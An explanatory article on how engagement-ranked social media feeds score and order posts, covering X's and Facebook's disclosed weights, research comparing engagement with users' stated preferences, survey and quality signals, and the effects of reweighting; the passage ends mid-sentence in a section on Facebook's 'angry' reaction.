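# Reweighting and Oversight of Recommendation Algorithms That Rank by Engagement

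## How an engagement-ranked feed is built

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or articles, for a particular user. Its most familiar product is the feed, the ordered stream of items people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Most large platforms rank the feed by engagement, meaning the actions they record (clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time). The software estimates how likely the user is to take each action on an item, combines the estimates into a single score and shows the highest-scoring items first. Reweighting means changing the weights, the numbers that set how much each estimate counts toward the score. Oversight covers the people and rules, inside and outside the company, that determine whether those weights can stay in use.

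A company may want advertising revenue, loyal users or even a healthier public debate, but Narayanan (2023) points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that there is no good way to connect such aims to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Companies use engagement instead because they can record almost at once whether the person reacted to each post in the feed.

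### From billions of items to a shortlist

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and industry practitioners, divides building a feed into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then selects a manageable number of candidates for the user, scores each one, and finally adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety.

Candidate selection is crude because it has to be quick. The software chooses from a pool that can run to billions of items, and it doesn't need to rank them at this stage. Narayanan puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred. On X, one request for the feed gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026.

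Those candidates come from two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts for likely matches. Before X ranks the two groups together, it discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August code.

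Weights can't help a post that was never shortlisted, so this early stage matters more than its crudeness suggests. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, in October 2026 Musk, who owns X, announced a new model for this stage, trained to find posts that people read from beginning to end. So on X, predicted engagement affects which posts are shortlisted, before any are scored.

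### Predicting each action

For every candidate post, a machine-learned model estimates the probability of each action the user might take. In Narayanan's simplified account, the model looks at how similar users have responded to similar posts. Similarity between users can depend on whom they follow, their language or their location, but it depends mostly on whether they have reacted to the same things. Records of behaviour dominate because there are so many of them. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos generates records on more than half a million videos.

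Predictions for any one person are still weak. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The models do better in aggregate, both at identifying posts with very wide appeal and at matching niche posts to the few people who want them.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions that X's model makes for each post. They include likes, replies and reposts, actions that signal displeasure (such as muting or reporting the author), and quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

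### The value model

The value model is the formula that combines the predictions into one score. In its common form it is a weighted sum:

**score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)**

Each p is the probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, as predicted by a model trained on data. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, w, which people at the company choose.

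To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 5, and three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The weights and probabilities are invented, and the probabilities are higher than most real ones.

| Post | P(like), weight 1 | P(comment), weight 10 | P(share), weight 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = **0.75** |
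| B: a friend's news | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = **0.45** |
| C: an explainer | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.15 = **0.37** |

The feed shows the posts in the order A, B, C. This user is four times as likely to like the friend's news as the angry post, but the angry post ranks higher because the comment term contributes 0.60 of its 0.75 score. The score is the same whether the comment is a thank-you or an insult. Moehring and colleagues class comments as an ambiguous signal because people comment on both what they like and what they dislike.

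The weights affect the order only through their ratios, such as a comment counting ten times as much as a like. If the platform doubled all three weights, every score would double and the order would stay the same.

Platforms vary the formula. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks by expected watch time, so its model predicts minutes watched, while others predict the chance of a click. A video the user ignores counts as zero, and one the user abandons after a minute counts as one minute. Other platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly. Moehring and colleagues explain that staff first write rules that give each kind of past behaviour a value, and the network learns from records labelled with those values. This moves the weights from the formula into the training data, where outsiders will find them harder to see.

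### What happens after the sum

Platforms seldom show items in the raw order of their scores. If a user likes one author's posts, many of that author's posts will score well, and a few people could fill the feed. To limit this, X lowers the scores of an author's later posts. The top post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, and the one after that keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* sets out. (The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked above.) X also multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow and of replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

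In the invented example, these two rules can change the order that the weights alone would give. If the angry post comes from a stranger, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.56 and it stays on top. If the same stranger also has a higher-scoring post in the feed, the angry post's score falls again, to 0.35, which puts it below both the friend's news and the explainer.

X then makes further adjustments. One can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that new accounts get some exposure. Another balances score against variety, so that neighbouring posts resemble each other less. A separate filter then decides whether X may show each post. It is stricter for people who don't follow the author, so X can withhold a post from recommendations while the author's followers still see it. Because the filter runs after ranking, X selects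 50 posts to fill 35 places. Finally, the software that inserts advertisements can reorder ordinary posts to avoid placing an advertisement next to unsuitable content.

### Weights disclosed up to 2023

Facebook's weights became public mainly because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. Narayanan pieces together the history from these and from the company's own descriptions. In 2010 Facebook used a hand-written formula called EdgeRank. It combined a value that engineers set for each type of item (higher for photos than for text, say) with a measure of how close the user was to the poster, and it marked items down as they aged. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank, and by 2018 engineers set weights only for types of interaction, no longer for types of item.

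That year, Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions", a score meant to show users more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands. The score was the weighted sum described above, adjusted for the user's closeness to the poster. A reshare carried 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5, though the weight on comments stayed high.

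Twitter published part of its code on GitHub in 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reported that a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reported that the formula also put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", and that the company had already changed the published file once since its release. Social Media Today wrote in January 2026 that X had not kept its promise to show later changes.

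### What platforms disclose in 2026

X tried again that month. It published code for a new ranking system, and Musk promised a fresh release every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought it of little use for understanding how X worked. On 13 August X added what had been missing, including the working weights. Antipov lists the main ones:

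| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quotation, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by other means | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
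| Reporting the post | −234 |

The report weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of past reports. Readers of the code soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov gives the average probability of a report as more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds. The size of a large weight therefore does not show whether it reflects strong disapproval or only compensates for a rare event.

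Exceptions to the list of weights can matter as much as the weights themselves. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that when two users follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. This boosts a friend's post substantially only if the model predicts that a reply is likely.

The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick tracks later releases with the help of an AI model. He reports weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", though nobody seems to have checked his figures. He reads this as a harsher penalty. It is harsher relative to replies and follows, whose weights he reports as unchanged, but milder relative to likes, because the penalty is now about 79 times the weight of a like, down from about 86.

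X still holds some things back. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, notes that the release leaves out the systems that use Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says that publishing them would help spammers. Nor did Musk attach any numbers to his October announcement, which also covered a better model of how long users will look at a post. In the August code a second of predicted viewing had a weight of only 0.004, so that 125 seconds equalled a certain like. X has not said how much the new models will count beside the older signals, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* observes. (Whether the published code is the code that X runs is a matter for auditors.)

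Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, discloses much less. Its *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that Facebook infers interests from the posts people like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals", and introduces tools that let users describe what they want in words, but it gives no weights. For TikTok, Moehring and colleagues name retention and time spent as the two key metrics, with predicted likes, comments and viewing beneath them. These descriptions show what kind of thing each company predicts, but they aren't detailed enough to work out which of two posts would rank higher.

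### Why position matters

Ranking removes no posts, but most people never reach the end of the feed, so the order affects which posts they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan cites this figure to explain why order matters so much even on a platform that shows only followed accounts. According to Social Media Today, the average X user sees 20 to 30 feed posts a day, fewer than the 35 that a single request returns, so few users see a post ranked fortieth.

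Even among the posts they see, people also tend to pay more attention to those near the top, which biases the data the model learns from. If a user reacts to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, Narayanan asks how much of that is due to taste and how much to position. Engineers have to separate the two. Otherwise, a post ranked high because of a bad prediction gets reactions because of its position, and those reactions then seem to confirm the prediction.

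Small differences in engagement can lead to large differences in reach. Narayanan suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another by the same author might get a hundred times the reach. That example is only illustrative, but he also cites figures showing that the top fifth of an account's videos gets 76% of the account's views on TikTok and 73% on YouTube.

### Why staff targets follow engagement

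Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and longer visits also give them more data for targeting ads. According to Moehring and colleagues, investors reward large audiences, and managers in turn reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the measures they use to judge those teams, which would let outsiders check this account against company records.

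Testing methods also favor short-term engagement. To try out a change, a team gives it to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else (an A/B test). Within days the team can see whether people open the app more often, which is soon enough to count toward quarterly targets. The team usually can't show that a change drove people away by slowly convincing them, over six months, that the app did them no good. Narayanan notes that companies can rarely run a test for that long, and by then so many other changes have gone out that nobody can tell which one was responsible.

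In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable posts but also led people to open the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. In effect, any improvement had to avoid reducing usage. Musk presented his October changes alongside a chart of "daily user active seconds", which he said was reaching new highs almost every day, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified the figures.

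### Objective, weights and authority

Someone who wants to temper a ranking of this kind can change three things. One is the objective, which is what the score is supposed to measure and so determines which predictions go into it. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. The company then changed the objective to watch time. The objective also limits what weights can do. If a platform never predicts whether a user will find an item worthwhile, no set of weights can favour worthwhile items except by luck.

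Changing the weights is the quickest way to change the ranking. Facebook cut one weight from 30 to 1.5 without building a new model, and a change like that affects every feed at once. But it is a crude way to adjust a feed. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over what their rankings promote, partly because they have left themselves so few numbers to adjust. He suspects that Facebook's 2020 correction also backfired, because it left comments weighted so far above everything else.

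Another question is who may change either one. Narayanan finds that Facebook's engineers tend to believe that the system should be neutral towards all content that doesn't break the rules, and that the algorithm knows better than its designers what users want. People who hold both views will hesitate to change a weight for any reason except engagement, even if they have the formal authority to do so. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president for product, told TechCrunch that engineers would consider code changes submitted by outsiders. Anyone can therefore propose a different weight for replies, but X's staff decide whether to adopt it.

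## Choosing another objective and a signal that measures it

A click or a reply shows that a post drew a reaction. A platform that treats the reaction as a sign of what the person wanted is assuming that people react most to posts they are glad to have seen. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more, on average, with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

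Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) quote him in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 people from platforms and research institutions. A journal version, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, followed in 2025. A non-engagement signal is evidence of an item's worth that isn't a by-product of use, such as a survey answer or a quality rating. The review separates what participants said about their own unnamed platforms from the public evidence, which ranges from published experiments to company blog posts and leaked Facebook documents. Some of the most encouraging claims about other objectives rest only on participants' accounts.

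### What people react to and what they say they want

Revealed preference is what an observer infers from people's behaviour, and stated preference is what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter conducted in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The chronological set provides a baseline, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

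The researchers express differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome varies among the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about the other political side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They also felt both happier (0.12) and angrier (0.27).

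Overall, participants wanted the tweets Twitter chose slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political choices less (−0.18 SD). Engagement looks like a passable guide to what people want in general but a bad guide to which political tweets they want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more of what they already believe.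 When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

The trial could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts by political opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in a national survey, and none of them used the new feed day to day.

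A later study of the same platform compared the feed with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes 19 values such as caring, tradition and dominance. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then checked whether the values a person ranked highly also appeared in the accounts they followed, the posts they reacted to, and the posts X's "For You" feed promoted.

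People tended to follow accounts whose posts reflected their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But among those posts, the values that X's feed promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The feed ranked posts about tradition, security and obeying rules higher, and posts about caring and concern for others lower.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
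|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People like and repost content they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X weighted predicted replies far more heavily than likes, so a model trained on this behaviour could learn to show people posts they object to. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is an overstatement because it isn't true of likes and reposts.

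The evidence for the explanation is also thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Their replication again found a gap between the parties, though the Republican figure turned slightly positive (0.037).

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, agreed with the diagnosis but said it was out of date. He said X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He also said this had cut ragebait (posts written to provoke) by an order of magnitude. The article includes no data to support his claim.

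In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. They blamed the ranking for this. When the researchers had them build a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources and rated the result as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement, though they were judging their own work. They still traded accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance to that person.

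This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. Their recruitment figures give some indication, since 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed a gap. All the interview findings come from 20 of those 34.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement ranking can accept most of these findings and still say that behaviour is the best evidence available. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

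1. Reading or watching something costs time, while a survey answer costs nothing, so behaviour is the more honest evidence of what people want.
2. People are the best judges of their own interests, so giving them what they choose makes them better off.
3. If a feed served them badly they would leave, and in fact they come back more often when a platform ranks by engagement.
4. A platform should therefore rank by predicted engagement.

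Economists have long distrusted stated preferences for the reason in step 1. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants. But a tap or a pause takes very little time or thought, and psychologists expect biases to be strongest in such quick, automatic choices. Effort doesn't settle what an action means either. An angry reply takes more effort than a like, yet in Epstein's data the reply differs most from the user's values.

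One experiment complicates step 2 by separating enjoying something from being better off for it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants, and enjoyed them more, but didn't feel better off afterwards. Compared with people whose recommendations matched their ideal wants, they thought their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Regret is self-reported, as enjoyment is, but willingness to return is close to the behaviour that platforms care about.

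The evidence for step 3 is good. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more and stay longer than users with chronological ones. The workshop review reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when researchers gave people semi-chronological feeds for three months in 2020. However, these experiments compare a chronological feed with the platform's whole ranking, which includes many terms for quality as well as predicted engagement. They therefore can't show that ranking by engagement alone would retain users better than ranking by a mixture of engagement and quality.

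A leaked Facebook experiment is evidence against the defence. The company removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. Anyone who argues for trusting behaviour therefore has to specify when to measure it, and choosing the two-year result means giving up the next click as the measure.

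Even a perfect reading of each user's wishes would leave out everybody else. Someone who shares a false rumour may be entirely satisfied with having seen it, and the harm falls on those who believe it next. The defence gives a platform good reason to keep engagement in the score. It gives a much weaker reason to let engagement stand alone, and least of all for political posts. (Who is entitled to choose the other objective is a question about authority, and no measurement answers it.)

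### Where an objective enters the system

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean when they say that a platform "maximises" something. A company sets overall goals, such as the number of people who use the service each day. Its teams have goals for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout, a group of users it keeps on the old version. The company uses tests of one or two weeks to decide whether a change goes live. The value model contains a term for each prediction about each item.

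A term in the value model needs a number for every candidate item before the user sees it. A language model can supply one by rating each item's hostility. Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, cannot be used this way because nobody knows how much a single post contributed to a user's return three months later. The company can still compare retention under two rankings to decide which to keep. Most objectives therefore need one signal to score items and another, slower one to check whether ranking by the first has helped.

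### Stated preference: asking about the item

The most direct signal is an item-level survey, a question about one post or video. Facebook has asked whether a post is "worth your time", and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video platform that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" A platform can put such questions to a random sample of users, whereas most likes and comments come from a small, very active minority.

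The wording of a survey question greatly affects the answers. Workshop participants had often seen users answer differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. They also found that asking whether a post was "worth your time" rarely drew anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, since the bar is low. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, warns that posts shown just before or beside a survey can also influence the response.

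A company can also choose a survey question to get the answer it wants. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. The platform can then present a judgement it had already made as the view of its users. An outsider assessing such a ranking should ask which questions the company tried and dropped.

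Users also state preferences without being asked, by tapping the X in the corner of a post. These taps are rare, and Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it added this light negative feedback to a model of what people dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%, according to leaked documents from 2022. However, people also report or block posts strategically, to hide them from others, so some platforms cap how much such signals count.

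### How a few answers score every item

Surveys produce very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* puts the click-through rate on its questionnaire below 2%. Suppose a platform asks about one viewing in a thousand and 2% of people answer. A million viewings then yield 20 answers, against a million records of viewing time. Platforms fill the gap by predicting the answers they don't have:

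1. The platform shows a question after a random sample of viewings and collects the answers.
2. It stores each answer with what it knew at the time about the item, the user and the user's engagement.
3. It trains a model to predict the answer from that information.
4. The model estimates an answer for every candidate item, and the estimate joins the value model as one more prediction with a weight of its own.

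Predicting a survey answer is in principle no different from predicting a like, but in practice the predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, with better results in certain cases. At 0.2, the model accounts for 4% of the variation in people's answers. If answers and predictions both followed a bell curve, the model would pick the better-rated of two surveyed viewings about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small advantage is almost meaningless for one person and one post, but it can add up across a whole feed, repeated every day.

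Some errors will not average out. The question is shown to a random sample of users, but fewer than 2% answer it, and those who do may be unusually pleased, irritated or patient. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some content than for other content (their example was cats versus politics). The model uses engagement data, so if most of its training answers concern pet videos, it may learn that long viewing means satisfaction and apply that to political posts, where Milli and colleagues found that engagement and preference diverge. The solution is to collect extra answers where the model does badly.

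There is some evidence that the method changes feeds. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It is less clear whether the method also keeps people on the platform. Several companies at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, and others have since cited this as a finding, but Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence for it.

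Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys in this way. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, based partly on conversations with designers and product managers, found that the practice was "far from pervasive" because surveys need careful design, give noisy answers and annoy people. Companies that send staff to a workshop on such signals are probably more interested in them than most.

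Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has promoted non-engagement signals most openly. Social Media Today quotes its argument that ranking purely on engagement can surface low-quality or harmful content, which its chief executive, Bill Ready, compares to "the car crash we can't look away from". Pinterest says its signals come from surveys inside the app and manual labelling of quality, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. It surveys users about "inspiration" and "relevance", and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that it uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems. A survey used this way only has to show whether people with the new ranking answer differently from people with the old one, which takes far fewer answers than scoring every item. All of this is Pinterest's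 own account of its work, and the Institute gives no figures for how much the surveys have changed Pinterest's feeds.

### Long-term user value: seeing who comes back

Long-term user value is what people still judge worthwhile after months, rather than what holds them for one session. Companies have a commercial reason to care about it and usually measure it by retention. Estimating the effect of each weight on retention takes many large, long experiments, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

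Platforms therefore look for signals that predict retention sooner. Workshop participants thought that reactions involving more effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item, following its author or writing a longer comment, predicted retention best. The public support for this comes from YouTube, which reported that clicks fell at first after its 2012 switch towards watch time, but retention rose in the long run.

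Retention can overstate or understate how much a service benefits its users. People may return out of habit to a service they would rather use less. They may also leave because the service worked. The dating app Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", and optimizing its ranking only for return visits would penalize matches that led couples to leave the app. Hinge has a better signal in "We Met", a feature that asks users how their dates went, but few platforms have an outcome that is so easy to ask about.

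Changes to ranking hardly affect how users answer survey questions about the service as a whole or about their lives. Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, one of the largest it ever made, raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that typical effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation are below 0.05 SD after one to six months. A team that makes well-being its target will therefore rarely learn whether it has succeeded.

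Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers but could hardly change well-being. Someone choosing an objective of this kind should name the experience they want more or less of and ask users about it.

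### Content quality: rating the item for everyone

A quality score describes the item and is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines. YouTube predicts which videos are "authoritative" and which resemble sensationalist tabloids. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has used professional raters alongside cruder signals, such as how much organic traffic a linked website receives.

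A ranking formula needs a separate term for quality because engagement often favours low-quality posts. In 2019 Facebook found that people in other countries, mainly Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already done well. Ranking by engagement doesn't demote the copied posts, since they do draw reactions.

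The extent to which quality and engagement conflict is hard to measure. If a platform ranks by both, a low-quality item reaches the feed only when its predicted engagement is high enough to compensate. Among the items people see, the two will then seem opposed even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Workshop participants still believed the conflict was real and large, particularly in politics and health, but an outsider who has only the posts that reached users can't confirm this by computing a correlation.

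How the effect changes over time matters most to someone who has to argue for a quality term inside a company. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. This is YouTube's own account, though the leaked Facebook experiment showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the results of a two-week test would have counted against ranking for quality.

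Expert ratings cost money for every item, so companies usually have experts rate a sample and train a classifier on it, or have them rate whole sources. NewsGuard's ratings, which Kim and colleagues used, apply to the outlet, so a careless article from a reliable newspaper scores as well as its best reporting. Crowd ratings are cheaper, but organised groups can manipulate them. Several platforms reward items that appeal to a varied audience (bridging-based ranking), because that kind of appeal is harder to fake.

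### Less hostility and other societal aims

A platform may also want things that no single user asks for, such as less hostility between political camps. It can't detect polarisation itself in an ordinary test, so it has to target some feature of the posts instead. Until recently, that meant paying people to label posts or training a separate classifier for each kind of content. Participants at the 2024 review's workshop speculated that generative AI would make labelling cheaper and faster. Two years later, Epstein and colleagues used a language model to label 19 values in people's feeds.

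Researchers have also ranked posts by such labels. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which a model scores posts on Schwartz's values and users set a weight for each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. The system lets each user choose among societal values, which carries the danger that Milli's simulation showed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches the user's own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He guessed that many people value diversity enough to ask for it, but said he has no data on this.

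A classifier is only useful if it measures what it is meant to measure. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answer the same questions about tweets as their human readers, and both sets of answers led to similar conclusions about Twitter's ranking. That is reassuring for an audit, which compares averages between two feeds, because errors that affect both feeds equally cancel out. But a ranking algorithm uses each label separately, so if the model mistakes a joke between friends for abuse, the platform demotes that joke even if the averages are accurate.

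Some mistakes occur because the model lacks information. GPT-4 was given only the text of the tweets, so it missed images, videos and linked pages. Other mistakes occur because the quality being measured depends on more than the post. People disagree about which values a post expresses, so the tool that Epstein and colleagues used adjusts its labels to the individual reader. Even a perfect reading of a post isn't enough to identify harassment, because the same words can be banter or a threat depending on who sends them and what happened before.

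If a feed is ranked by a classifier to reduce hostility, finding less hostility with the same classifier proves very little, because that would happen even if its labels were poor. The result has to be checked with a separate measure, such as Meta's TRIPS survey, which asked Facebook and Instagram users what they had experienced in the past seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. In 2020, Instagram users who had received recent changes reported bullying as often as a holdout group without them, but described it as less severe.

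## Changing the weights

In the invented feed from earlier, the angry post (A) scored 0.75, the friend's news (B) 0.45 and the explainer (C) 0.37. A comment counted as much as ten likes, and comments supplied most of A's score, so the obvious remedy is to lower the weight on comments. The table below shows the effect of doing this while keeping the like weight at 1 and the share weight at 5.

| Comment weight | A: angry post | B: friend's news | C: explainer | Order |
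|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.37 | A, B, C |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | A, B, C |
| 2.2 | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.292 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | C, B, A |

Halving the weight takes 0.30 off the angry post's score but doesn't change what the user sees. The order stays the same until the weight falls to 2.5, and by 2 it has reversed completely. A real feed has far more posts, and far more weights at which two posts swap places, so its overall response is smoother. Still, it is hard to predict a cut's effect from its size. An engineer learns more by rescoring old feeds with the new weight and counting how many posts change places.

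Changing a signal's weight makes sense when the signal is misleading for most content, and the change is easy to reverse. Shares are a natural first candidate, because participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on had often seen shares and quality move in opposite directions, especially for posts that spread through long chains of resharing.

If a signal is misleading mainly for one kind of content, the platform can change its weight for that kind alone. In 2021 Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently. If the angry post is political, only the 0.05 from likes remains, and the post drops to last. But a careful political post loses the same terms, so political content as a whole ranks lower relative to other content. In *Ranking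 Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says that when platforms stop rewarding engagement, they should reward quality instead, so that better political posts can fill the gap.

### Facebook's angry reaction

In their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal Facebook documents to reconstruct the best-documented change to a single weight. Facebook had added five emoji reactions to the like button, and from 2017 its ranking counted each reaction as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger feeling. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged users to tap "angry" to show that they disliked something, which would have brought them more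 of it.

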